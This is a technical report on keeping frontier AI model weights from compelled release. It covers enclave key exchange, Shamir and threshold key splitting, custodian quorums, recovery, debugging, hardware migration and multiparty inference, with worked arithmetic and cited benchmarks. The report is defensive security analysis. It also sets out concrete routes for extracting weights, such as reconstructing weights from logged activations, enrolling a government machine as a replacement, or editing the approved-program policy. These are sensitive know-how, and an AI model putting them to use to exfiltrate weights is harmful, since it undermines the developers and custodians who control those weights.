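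Limits on staff access also make it more awkward for a developer to comply secretly with a government order to copy the weights. Under RAND's rules, making a full copy involves several people and an executive and leaves a record, and any of those people might object or resign. But if up to 20 employees can make copies, the company can probably find others who will. At level 4, RAND also wants staff to know how to report suspicious access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI if a senior executive is involved, though this would help little if the FBI had delivered the order.

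## Can the decryption key be divided so that no single party can release the weights?

Yes, a developer can divide the key among, say, five custodians so that releasing it takes any three of them. An order served on the developer alone then fails to produce the weights, as long as new enclave code and changes to the key policy also need approval from three custodians. Dividing the key does little against an order to use a copy of the model that is already running. It also fails if one government can give orders to three of the custodians.

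### How an enclave gets the key

With an undivided key, a single key service decides whether an enclave may have it. The designs of Pattern Labs and Anthropic and of NVIDIA combine into an exchange like this:

1. The enclave makes a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
2. The key service sends the enclave a random number that it will never use again.
3. The chip signs an attestation containing the enclave's measurement, the random number and the temporary public key.
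4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy.
5. The enclave sends the wrapped data key. The service unwraps it, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its temporary private key and decrypts the weights.

The machine's operator carries all these messages, because the enclave has no other connection to the outside world. If the operator resends an old attestation, the service rejects it because its random number is out of date. If the operator passes off the enclave's attestation as its own, only the enclave can read the reply. Swapping in a different public key would invalidate the chip's signature.

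*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a design for protecting small add-ons to a model's weights, shows how this works on an Intel processor. The enclave uses SHA-512 to hash the random number, the public key of its connection and several other details. The 64-byte result fills a field that the chip signs. The add-on's owner sends a 256-bit key only after checking the hash and the rest of the attestation.

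The key service can run in three places, and each exposes it to different orders:

| Where the key service runs | Who could obey an order | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The developer, by editing the policy, or the provider, by bypassing it | Two companies can each release the key |
| Developer's own machine | The developer | The developer must build a secure service and check attestations correctly |
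| Inside the enclave | The developer, if it can approve a new program that exports the key | The key may be lost if every enclave stops |

In each case, one company may be able to release the key by itself.

### Splitting a secret into shares

Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret in 1979. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. Whoever divides it picks a random number, here 17, and uses it as the slope of a line:

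f(x) = 42 + 17x (mod 97)

"Mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. The custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. A fourth custodian would receive 13, because 42 + 68 = 110 and dividing 110 by 97 leaves 13.

Two points determine a line, so any two custodians can find where it crosses zero:

- Custodians 1 and 2: 2 × 59 − 76 = 42
- Custodians 2 and 3: 3 × 76 − 2 × 93 = 42
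- Custodians 1 and 3: (3 × 59 − 93) / 2 = 42

A single custodian learns nothing about the secret. A share of 59 fits a secret of 42 with a slope of 17, and it fits a secret of 10 with a slope of 49 equally well. Every other secret from 0 to 96 also has a slope that fits, so no amount of computing power can narrow the choice.

To require three custodians, the scheme uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. In general, requiring t custodians takes a polynomial of degree t − 1. A real key is a number of about 256 bits, and the modulus must be larger than the key.

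*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that re-runs AI queries to check their results and uses a scheme of this kind to protect encrypted data. Each of several key servers checks the enclave's attestation and then sends its share of the key over an encrypted connection. The enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the data, and erases the key when it has finished.

With Shamir's method, the whole key exists in one place at two times. Whoever divides the key has to know it and could keep a copy. Later, the enclave that reassembles the key could leak it, giving access to every file the key protects.

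### Decrypting without assembling the key

Threshold decryption avoids both. No single user has the whole decryption secret, so users must collaborate to decrypt (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025, *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*). Each custodian uses its share to do part of the decryption, and only the partial results are combined.

The earlier shares can show how. Take a number g for which g^97 = 1, so that exponents also work modulo 97. The custodians' public key is h = g^42. To wrap a data key K, the enclave picks a random r and stores two numbers:

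c = g^r and d = K × h^r

Because h^r equals c^42, anyone who can compute c^42 can divide d by it and recover K. Custodian 1 computes c^59, and custodian 2 computes c^76. The enclave combines them:

(c^59)² / c^76 = c^(118 − 76) = c^42

Neither the custodians nor the enclave ever computes the number 42. With numbers of realistic size, c^59 doesn't reveal the exponent 59 either, for the same reason that an onlooker can't break a Diffie–Hellman exchange.

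The custodians can also create the key jointly, so that no one ever knows all of it. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes three sites that take turns adding to a joint public key, each keeping its own secret share. In an earlier version of the system, one master site held the whole key and could in principle have decrypted every other site's data. In the divided version, all three sites must help to decrypt a result. The answers matched an unencrypted calculation to within about two trillionths.

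Dividing the key gives model weights only limited protection. The enclave never obtains the master key, so a leak from it doesn't expose other files, but it does obtain K, which is enough to decrypt the model it runs. Keeping the weights from the enclave as well would require a method of computing on divided weights.

Split keys already protect signatures on a large scale. *SplitForge*, submitted in response to a call for threshold schemes by the US standards agency NIST, describes the method behind Smart-ID, an electronic identity service in which a user's device and a server must cooperate to sign. The paper also proposes a version for decryption.

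### Root keys and Signal's PINs

Hardware security modules divide control in a simpler way. A single module holds the whole key and uses it only after enough people have presented their smart cards. Shamir's scheme enforces the quorum mathematically, but the module relies on software, so a flaw in that software, or an order to the company that writes it, could defeat the rule.

The best-known example protects DNSSEC, which lets computers check that the internet's address records are genuine. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, keeps the root key in secure hardware at two American sites. At least three of the seven outside custodians assigned to a site must take part before staff can use the key. They normally meet four times a year, and each meeting produces enough signatures for about three months. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, custodians entrusted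 ICANN staff with the keys to their safe-deposit boxes, and the staff produced enough signatures for nine months. One organisation's staff had temporarily carried out a procedure designed to require independent people.

Signal divides trust between technologies. Its Secure Value Recovery service lets users who lose their phones recover a secret with a short PIN, and enclaves limit the number of guesses. In *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained that, if the enclave worked, even Signal's developers acting under duress couldn't retrieve a user's secret. At the time, the service relied entirely on Intel's enclaves. *Does Signal's secure value recovery really work* (2020) suggested that the US government could ask Intel to sign keys for a malicious enclave, which would join the service and copy everyone's secrets, though the post's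 author said they were not an expert on these enclaves.

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version that addresses this worry by spreading each user's protection across Intel enclaves at Microsoft, AMD enclaves at Google and Nitro enclaves at AWS. An attacker who breaks two of the three still can't reconstruct the secret. Recovery takes 365 milliseconds on average, and the servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year. Signal had deployed part of the system to millions of users by July 2024 and was rolling out the rest.

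An order to Intel alone would therefore fail. But Signal runs all three sets of enclaves, and all the chip makers and cloud companies involved are American. Connell and colleagues considered dividing the system among separate organisations but concluded that reliable, trustworthy ones were difficult and expensive to find. A developer looking for custodians would have the same problem.

### Testing a 3-of-5 scheme

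Suppose an American developer has one closed model. An enclave creates the data key and encrypts the weights, and the developer destroys every other usable copy. Five custodians then create a joint master key that any three of them can use together. The custodians are the developer, an American university, an American auditing firm, a Swiss foundation and a Japanese bank. Each runs its own key service and checks attestations itself.

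Suppose a US court orders the developer to hand over the weights. The developer has the encrypted file and only one share of the key, so it can truthfully say that it can't decrypt the file alone. The court may then ask whether the developer can make the custodians of the other shares help. If its contracts let it instruct the custodians, or dismiss them and appoint new ones, the court could order it to use that power. Dividing the key therefore protects against such an order only if the custodians are free to refuse and the developer can't replace them by itself.

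The government could also serve orders on the university and the auditing firm. Together with the developer's share, that would give it the three shares it needs, and the Swiss and Japanese custodians might never hear about it. Replacing the auditing firm with a Canadian one would leave only two shares in the United States. A scheme that needs t custodians resists one government only if that government can compel no more than t − 1 of them. Choosing a foreign custodian may not be enough, since a Japanese bank with a New York branch may also have to obey American courts. Governments can also cooperate, and with two shares at home, the American government would need only one ally. If the custodians were in five different countries, three governments would have to act together.

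This protection also lets any three custodians block a release, because the other two are too few to approve one. To resist its own government, the developer has given foreign institutions, and perhaps their governments, the power to stop it from restarting its model.

Custodians who are bribed or under orders could also combine their shares on an ordinary computer and skip the attestation. Keeping each share in a hardware security module that responds only to approved enclaves would make this harder. Canard and colleagues study how to trace people who leak their shares, which could deter a corrupt custodian but not one obeying a court order.

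Finally, the court could order the developer to use a copy that is already running. The custodians are not needed once the copy has started, so the developer could analyse intercepted emails for the government by submitting them like any other request. An order to export the weights is harder to obey, because the approved program has no export function and starting a different program requires three custodians. Without their help, the developer would have to find a flaw in the program or attack the hardware.

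Custodians could regain some control over running copies if their permission expired. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released for models that run on customers' machines. The standard requires a running program to renew its authorisation at set intervals, and to stop serving the model and erase its key if the authorisation lapses, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. If each daily renewal needed approval from three custodians, they could stop a misused model within about a day by withholding it. They would have to know about the misuse, though, and a secrecy order might prevent the developer from telling them. The enclave would also need a clock that the operator couldn't turn back.

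### Who can change the policy?

Dividing the key does not stop a single party from releasing the weights if that party decides which programs the custodians' machines will approve. Suppose all five key services help decrypt the weights for any program whose measurement is on a list signed by the developer. A court could order the developer to add a program that exports the weights, and all five services would then help that program decrypt them, just as a single key service would if its policy were changed.

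Approving a new measurement must therefore require the same three custodians as releasing the key, and each custodian's machine must enforce that rule. The rule must also cover the approved reference values, the verifier's policy and the key service's configuration, all of which NVIDIA's key-release authority controls. A developer that controlled any of these alone might be able to approve a vulnerable chip or debug mode. The list of custodians and the required number of approvals also need protection, or the developer could change "three of five" to "one of five".

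*EigenAI* divides the key among several servers, each of which checks that the enclave runs an authorised program before releasing its share. This protects the key if a few servers are dishonest. But if one company chose the authorised programs, an order to that company could still make every server release its share.

The Weight Custody Manifest requires both the model's builder and a custodian to sign the release policy. In a software demonstration, the Agentic AI Foundation received the key when it presented an approved measurement and was refused when it presented a changed one. The standard divides approval of the policy, not the key. One custodian runs the release service, so an order to that custodian might be enough to get the key released if the custodian also controls the service's code.

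Custodians also have to understand what they are signing. If they sign every update the developer describes as urgent, the developer can still obey an order to release the weights by labelling the necessary update urgent. Custodians need engineers who can read the code and recognise code that would let someone extract the weights.

A false attestation could fool all five custodians at once. If they all used the same vendor's verification service, as NVIDIA's architecture allows, one false verdict would release the key. Running separate verifiers would fix that, but someone with a stolen signing key could still forge evidence that every verifier accepts. Signal reduces this risk by spreading each secret over three kinds of enclave. But a model's weights have to come together on the machines that run it, so all five custodians have to trust the same hardware.

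### Sixty restarts a week

A cluster that failed as often as the one that trained Llama 3 would restart about 60 times a week, and its enclaves would need the key from the custodians each time. If people had to approve every restart and took half an hour, the cluster would be idle for 30 hours a week, or 18% of the time. ICANN's custodians can attend in person because they are needed only four times a year.

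Automatic key services are much faster. Whether enough of them are online depends on how reliable each one is. If each is available with probability p, and they fail independently, the chance that at least three of five can respond is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Arrangement | Each available 99% of the time | Each available 80% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| One key service | 99% | 80% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 99.999% | 94.2% |
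| All 5 of 5 | 95.1% | 32.8% |

A 3-of-5 scheme can be more reliable than a single service because it works with two custodians offline. Requiring all five would be safer against orders, but even if each were available 99% of the time, about three of the 60 weekly restarts would have to wait. Failures may not be independent, because one faulty update could take down every service that uses the same software.

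Routine maintenance also causes delays. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for the system to "fail closed", refusing the key whenever the evidence, policy or reference values don't match. If technicians update a server's firmware before the custodians have approved the new version, the model won't start there. To avoid this, the developer would have to get approvals in advance and run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

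The sensible compromise is for the five services to release the key automatically whenever a listed program starts or restarts on a listed server, and for three custodians to review any new program or server. But the custodians would then never consider why the developer is starting another copy, so the developer could start one for the government as easily as for a customer.

Signal reduces the need for restarts by copying data between running enclaves. Connell and colleagues explain that a new server connects to an existing one, the two check that their measurements match, and the existing server sends the data. Signal runs seven servers in different places and replaces them one at a time for certain security updates. Enclaves running a model could pass on its data key in the same way, and the developer would need the custodians only if every enclave stopped at once. That would save time,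 but it would also let the developer make more running copies without asking anyone. If every enclave stopped and three custodians had lost their shares, the weights could be permanently lost unless the developer had arranged emergency recovery.

Signal is stricter about new code. Enclaves with different measurements can't exchange data, so users' secrets reach a new version only through the users' own phones. Each app contains a list of accepted measurements and disconnects from any enclave whose measurement isn't on it. An update takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and Signal must run both versions during that time. For model weights, the custodians would have to check each new version's measurement and send it their shares of the key, as the phones do with users' secrets.

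### Proposals for model weights

The Weight Custody Manifest is the closest of these systems to a working product for weights. OPAQUE says it has run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but Pogorelec notes that the public demonstration uses made-up attestations, a placeholder key and no enclave. The demonstration's 91 tests check the software's logic but not a GPU's signatures.

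A more ambitious plan would divide control between countries. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a group of democracies jointly building AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights and distribute parts to all nine, if this proved technically feasible. Decryption would need two-thirds of the members, or six of the nine. The scheme is intended mainly to stop the United States from taking the model for itself.

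Nine equal shares of the key wouldn't quite match the project's voting rules. Releasing weights would also require two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would have 52%, which gives it a veto. But any six of the other countries could combine their shares and decrypt the weights without the United States. To match the rules, the scheme would have to make the American share required, for example by wrapping the key a second time.

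Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, which could seize machines that had already loaded the weights. Forethought therefore proposes adding kill switches to the data centres and giving the leaders of every founding country access to the switches.

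## What access do recovery, debugging and hardware replacement require?

A developer needs some way to restore a lost key, inspect a model that is training badly and move the weights to new machines. A government can order the developer to use any of these forms of access. The developer can restrict each one, but removing them all would risk losing the model, slow its training and keep it on ageing chips.

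### How often training restarts

Large training runs stop so often that developers have automated most of the recovery. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. There were also 47 planned interruptions, for work such as firmware upgrades. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in that period.

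In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, which restarted from a checkpoint 20 times. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs.

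| GPUs | Average time between interruptions |
|---:|---:|
| 504 | 3.2 days |
| 1,024 | 7.9 hours |
| 16,384 (Llama 3) | 2.8 hours |
| About 32,000, at eight per server | 2.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes |

If every failure stopped the whole job for ten minutes, a 100,000-GPU cluster would spend 44% of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues raise this to 80% by splitting the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model. Only the group with the fault restarts, and it copies the current weights from GPUs in the healthy groups.

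At one failure every 18 minutes, the weights are copied to a replacement machine 80 times a day, so no person could approve each copy. If the system used enclaves, the healthy machines would have to check each replacement's attestation themselves. Otherwise, a government could get the weights by having its own machine join as a replacement.

### Losing the last copy of the key

A checkpoint on disk survives a crash, but it is useless if the only copy of the key was in the memory of an enclave that has stopped. If each interruption in Meta's 32,000-GPU job had wiped one server's memory, a key held on a single server would have had about a 19% chance of being lost within 90 days.

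Copying the key to several enclaves makes its loss much less likely, unless a power cut or faulty update stops them all at once. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes simultaneous failures as extremely rare, but includes a plan for a failed network switch that takes out 32 machines together.

Few companies would accept even a small risk of losing a frontier model. A 54-day stretch of Llama 3's training used up to 21 million GPU-hours, which would cost $42 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A sensible developer therefore backs up the encrypted weights and keeps a recovery key that can decrypt them if every enclave stops.

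If the developer keeps the recovery key in its own safe, a court can order it to open the safe, and the enclaves no longer protect the weights. The strictest alternative is quorum recovery, in which the developer divides the recovery key among custodians, as it would the everyday key. The custodians' machines release their shares only to an enclave running an approved program. The developer could still stage an outage on a government's orders, but the custodians would only restart the usual program, which can't export the weights.

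Requiring more custodians to recover the key protects better against orders but makes accidental loss more likely. Suppose each of five custodians independently has a 5% chance of losing its share during the model's life. If any three can recover the key, the chance of losing it for good is 0.12%. If recovery takes four, the chance is 2.3%, about 20 times as high. The custodians would also have to rehearse, and in a real emergency customers would have no service until enough of them had responded.

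### What engineers need to see

Engineers sometimes have to inspect the weights directly. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held them and found that it was faulty.

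A chip can return a wrong result without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training.

In confidential mode, software inside the enclave can still print the weights, but engineers lose many of the tools that show why a GPU is slow. NVIDIA (2025) warns that its firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, and that a standard function for timing GPU work becomes inaccurate.

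Developer mode turns the performance counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). A key service that checks attestation will therefore not release the key. This check matters because a GPU in developer mode is already marked as ready, so it can accept work without passing attestation. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, which should happen only after attestation.

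Engineers can examine the weights only if the approved program includes a way to do so. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues bans writing and running code interactively near the weights, which makes an unfamiliar fault much harder to investigate.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, need even more access. They read the weights and record activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, each of which passes on 7,168 numbers per token, so one token's activations take up about 1.3 MB at two bytes per number. Sending that out would take about nine minutes under RAND's example limit on outgoing data, which is 5% of the weights' size per year. Most of this research would therefore have to happen inside the protected area.

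Activations can also reveal the weights. In the earlier model with one weight, anyone who sees 3 go in and 2.1 come out can work out that the weight is 0.7. A layer with 7,168 inputs takes at least 7,168 such observations, but researchers may record millions of tokens. A government could order the developer to log activations in detail and then calculate most of the weights from the logs, even if no tool printed the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention interpretability as another use for confidential computing but don't design a system for it.

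### Thirty-one code updates in a month

Training code changes constantly, and in an enclave each new version needs approval. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts for changes to code or data across ByteDance's training jobs in three months, which made up 17.3% of all recorded incidents. One month-long run had 31 such updates, and its engineers reverted to older code 14 times.

By the end, the updates had made that run's use of its GPUs 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. The developers would have missed that gain if they had frozen the code on the first day.

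Most updates can wait a little. ByteDance's system applies urgent fixes immediately but holds others until the next failure, or for about 24 hours if nothing fails. That delay would leave time for the one-day review RAND suggests for level 4, though outside custodians might take longer.

Changing a setting can be as risky as changing the code. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's engineers could turn on extra tracing through online settings, without releasing new code or restarting the job. In an enclave, the measurement might not reflect such a change, because it covers what the enclave loaded at the start. A developer under orders could turn on detailed logging of activations the same way. To prevent this, the approved program would have to limit which settings anyone can change while it runs.

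The software that processes customer requests also needs updates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that it includes outside components, such as the Linux kernel and PyTorch, a common AI library, and that a flaw in any of them puts the enclave at risk.

### Debugging on a test model

The strictest approach is to debug on a test model whenever possible and log all work on the real one. ByteDance uses test models to find faulty machines. When training produces invalid numbers and the standard tests find nothing, each machine loads a model with the same type of structure as the real one but preset weights, and runs one training step on a fixed input. Engineers can then remove any machine that gives the wrong output without looking at the real weights.

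If that doesn't find the fault, the system can re-run a smaller version of the job on groups of machines. For example, with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first round puts them in groups of four, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second round groups them by their remainder when divided by six, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so it must be faulty.

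A developer could run this second test with preset weights too, but it would miss faults that appear only with particular numbers. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of silent data corruption in ByteDance's clusters.

For the remaining faults, engineers could use approved tools on the real model inside the enclave. A tool that searched for extreme values and printed only their positions could have found Meta's 32 parameters without revealing the other 2 trillion. But someone has to write the tool, which is hard before anyone knows what the fault looks like, and custodians then have to review it. If a job on 9,600 GPUs stopped for a day during the review, it would lose 230,400 GPU-hours.

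### Moving the weights to new chips

Training jobs routinely take on replacement machines. ByteDance keeps about four spares for a job with 1,024 machines, and Lablup's cluster had three for its 60 machines. ByteDance's system may remove eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because finding the exact ones would take longer. The replacements receive part of the model, so the developer has to add the IDs of their chips to its approved list before or during the run.

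Developers also move models to newer generations of chips. Suppose an enclave has sealed the data key, meaning it has encrypted the key so that only its own chip can decrypt it. To move the model, the old enclave acts as the key service. It checks the new enclave's attestation against a list of approved destinations and sends the data key, encrypted so that only the new enclave can decrypt it. The new enclave then seals the key to its own chip.

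Anyone who can add a machine to that list can decide where the model goes. A court could order the developer to add a government machine and describe it as part of a new data centre.

The developer can't finish the list when it builds the old enclave, because the next generation of chips may not exist yet, and requirements change between generations. NVIDIA's release notes specify different firmware and a newer verifier for Blackwell than for Hopper, and the eight-GPU Protected PCIe mode works only on Hopper. The old enclave could instead accept any future chip that NVIDIA certifies, but then a government that forced NVIDIA to certify a fake chip could obtain the weights.

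Switching to another company's chips is harder still. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. If a developer runs the same model on all of them, the least secure chip determines how safe the weights are.

In the strictest design, the custodians would approve migration targets in advance. They would list specific chips by ID, along with the minimum firmware version, the program each chip may run and a deadline for the move. A government that wanted the weights on an unlisted machine would then need the custodians' help as well as the developer's. But the developer would have to choose and test new hardware months ahead, and pay to run both the old and new machines during the move.

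Removing a chip from the approved list should be easier than adding one. After an attack such as BadFuse, a single custodian should be able to block the vulnerable chips immediately, although this would also let one custodian interrupt the service.

### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple gave up its own access to the cluster of hardware security modules that protects iCloud Keychain backups, which contain customers' saved passwords. When a user tries to recover a backup, a majority of the modules must agree before the cluster releases it, according to Apple. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record needed for recovery.

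The modules' firmware contains these rules, and Apple has destroyed the administrative cards that allowed changes to it. If anyone tries to alter the firmware or get at the private key, the cluster deletes the key.

CircleID (2016) reports that Apple destroyed the cards in a blender. It also describes a hypothetical in which Apple instead kept one copy in the safe of its chief executive, Tim Cook, and another in the safe of James Comey, then the director of the FBI. Users would have noticed no difference, but a court could have ordered Apple to use its card to change the rules, which Apple cannot do once the cards are destroyed.

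Apple can accept this because the system protects backups. Someone who loses one usually still has the passwords on a phone or laptop and can make a new backup. At worst, they have to reset their passwords. The same is true for most users even if the whole cluster deletes its key.

A strict design for a frontier model leaves no usable copy outside the enclaves. If the key were lost, every customer would lose the model at once, and the developer would have to spend months training a replacement that might not behave quite the same way. Apple's modules also do one small job that rarely needs to change, whereas the software that runs a model must be updated for new chips and newly discovered flaws.

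A one-way design might suit an older model that the developer has replaced with a better one. The developer could freeze the program, choose the last machines that will run it, destroy the recovery key and accept that the model will be lost when those machines fail. But by then, a government would probably want the newer model.

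## Can several parties run a model without any of them holding its weights?

Three companies can jointly run a 7-billion-parameter model using multiparty computation, in which each company holds only numbers that look random. No machine ever holds the plaintext weights, whereas one does with enclaves or divided keys. Multiparty computation is thousands of times too slow for a frontier model, however. Splitting the model by layers is fast enough, but each party then holds part of the model in plaintext.

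### One weight, two parties

Additive secret sharing splits a weight into shares that are all needed to recover it. For example, suppose the weight is 3 and all arithmetic is modulo 17. If the developer picks 10 at random as the first share, the second must also be 10, because 10 + 10 = 20, and dividing 20 by 17 leaves 3. The developer gives one share to each of two parties and destroys the original weight. Neither party can learn anything about the weight from its own share, because the other share could be any number from 0 to 16. Shamir's method for dividing keys, by contrast, can recover the secret from only some of the shares.

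A customer sends the input 5 to both parties. Each multiplies it by its share, 10, to get 50, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17. The customer adds the two remainders to get 32, which leaves 15 when divided by 17. This is the correct output, 3 × 5, and neither party has seen the weight 3.

A model's weights are fractions, so the software first turns them into whole numbers. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that multiplies each weight by 2^18 and rounds the result, so 0.7 becomes 183,501. The system then does its arithmetic modulo 2^64.

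### Why the activations must stay secret too

As with logged activations, a party that saw both a layer's inputs and its outputs could solve for the weights. Suppose the weights are a 2-by-2 matrix:

- The input (1, 0) gives (2, 4), which is the matrix's first column.
- The input (0, 1) gives (7, 1), which is its second column.

After two observations, the observer knows all four weights. Other pairs of inputs work too, as long as neither input is a multiple of the other, because the observer can solve simultaneous equations for the weights.

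The parties must therefore keep each layer's inputs and outputs in shares too. *Federated Inference* (2026) describes a service that does this. The model's owner divides its parameters among several parties, the customer divides the question among them, and only the customer reassembles the answer.

This makes multiplication harder. If the weight is w₁ + w₂ and the input is x₁ + x₂, their product includes w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and each of those terms needs a number from both parties. A Beaver triple solves the problem. *CryptPEFT* (2025) defines it as three shared values a, b and c, where c = ab. The parties receive their shares of a random triple in advance, then publish w − a and x − b and use this identity:

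wx = c + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

With the same weight and input as before, it works like this:

| Modulo 17 | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight w | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Input x | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Random a | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Random b | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| c = ab | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| w − a, published | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| x − b, published | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Share of wx | 7 | 8 | 15 |

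Each party computes the first three terms of the identity with its own shares of a, b and c, and party 1 adds the last term. Both parties see the published 16 and 13, but every possible weight and input fits those numbers equally well. They need a new triple for each multiplication, because if they hid two weights with the same a, the difference between the published numbers would equal the difference between the weights.

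PUMA avoids triples by using three servers. It splits each number into three shares and gives each server two of them, so for every pair of shares, one server holds both and can multiply them. The servers still have to exchange messages after each multiplication. Any two servers together have all three shares.

### Softmax and the speed of the network

Running a language model takes more than multiplication and addition. Its attention layers use softmax, the formula that turned the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" into percentages. Softmax requires exponentials and a division, and in practice the software also finds the largest score to keep the numbers manageable.

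PUMA replaces the exponential eˣ with (1 + x/32)³², which it computes by squaring five times. For x = −1, this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. Each squaring requires another exchange of messages and must finish before the next can start. Comparing two scores also takes extra work, because a share of 10 doesn't show whether the hidden number is positive or negative. The parties have to convert their shares into shares of individual bits and compute on those.

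These exchanges, called rounds, make distance expensive. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, estimate the time for one pass through a model as:

time = computation + 2 × traffic / bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time

They apply this to BERT-base, an old language model with 110 million parameters. A pass takes 3.36 seconds when the round-trip time for a message is 0.5 milliseconds, and 9.94 seconds on a somewhat slower link with a round-trip time of 4 milliseconds. Those figures imply about 1,100 rounds. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) uses 70 milliseconds for long-distance connections. At that speed, the rounds alone would take 78 seconds.

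Huang and colleagues treat long-distance connections as the realistic case, because it is hard to guarantee that the parties won't collude if their servers are in one place or belong to one provider. Putting the parties in different countries also makes it harder for a government to compel all of them, but the distance slows down every round of communication.

BERT-base has 12 layers, so it needs about 93 rounds per layer. At that rate, a model with Kimi K3's 93 layers would need about 8,600 rounds per token. At 70 milliseconds per round, that would take ten minutes, and faster chips wouldn't reduce it.

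### From PUMA to GPU protocols

In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B this way. Its title says five minutes, but the measured time was 200 seconds for one token with an eight-token prompt. Newer systems use GPUs and a method called function secret sharing, which needs fewer rounds of communication. A dealer prepares a pair of keys in advance for each nonlinear step. During the computation, the two servers publish the hidden number plus a random mask, and each applies its own key to the masked number. Their outputs add up to the right answer. Each key works only once, so the servers need a huge supply.

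Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems. The table combines some of their figures with other published results:

| System | Model | Parties | Time for one pass or token | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B | 3 CPU servers, 0.1 ms apart | 200 s, then 164 s for the next token | About 2 GB | Dong and colleagues |
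| SIGMA (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2 GPU servers and a dealer | 38 s | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of keys | Das and colleagues |
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B | 2 CPU servers | 832 s | 5.6 GB | Das and colleagues |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B, 64-token input | 2 GPU servers and a dealer | 8.9 s | 134 GB of keys | Ma and colleagues |
| FuseFSS (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B, 64-token input | 2 GPU servers and a dealer | 10.6 s | 160 GB of keys | Ma and colleagues |

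The times for SIGMA and FuseFSS don't include the time needed to make and deliver the keys. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public unless stated otherwise, because its main purpose is to hide the customer's question. Hiding the weights too would probably take longer. More generally, Das and colleagues found that the systems' test conditions differed so much that only one of 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable.

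The models run this way have also stopped growing. Through mid-2026, the largest conventional model run under full protection was still SIGMA's, at 13 billion parameters, while models run without that protection had passed a trillion. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, notes that most tests use models no larger than BERT.

### How large is the gap?

Suppose a frontier model normally writes 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds. PUMA's 164 seconds per token is about 8,000 times slower, and that was for a 7-billion-parameter model. Das and colleagues projected the cost of larger models from the published measurements. For a model with 405 billion parameters, their projections compare with the assumed normal speed as follows:

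| Method | Time per token | Slower by a factor of | Time for a 500-token answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SIGMA, without key delivery | 384 s | 19,000 | 2.2 days |
| PUMA | 2.6 hours | 470,000 | 54 days |
| BumbleBee | 13 hours | 2.3 million | 9 months |

These figures are rough, because 405 billion parameters is 31 times the size of the largest model anyone had measured. The gap in total output may be even larger, since an ordinary GPU serves many customers at once. In tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith, one H100 running Mistral-7B produced 1,459 tokens per second, or about 240,000 tokens in the time PUMA's three CPU servers took to produce one.

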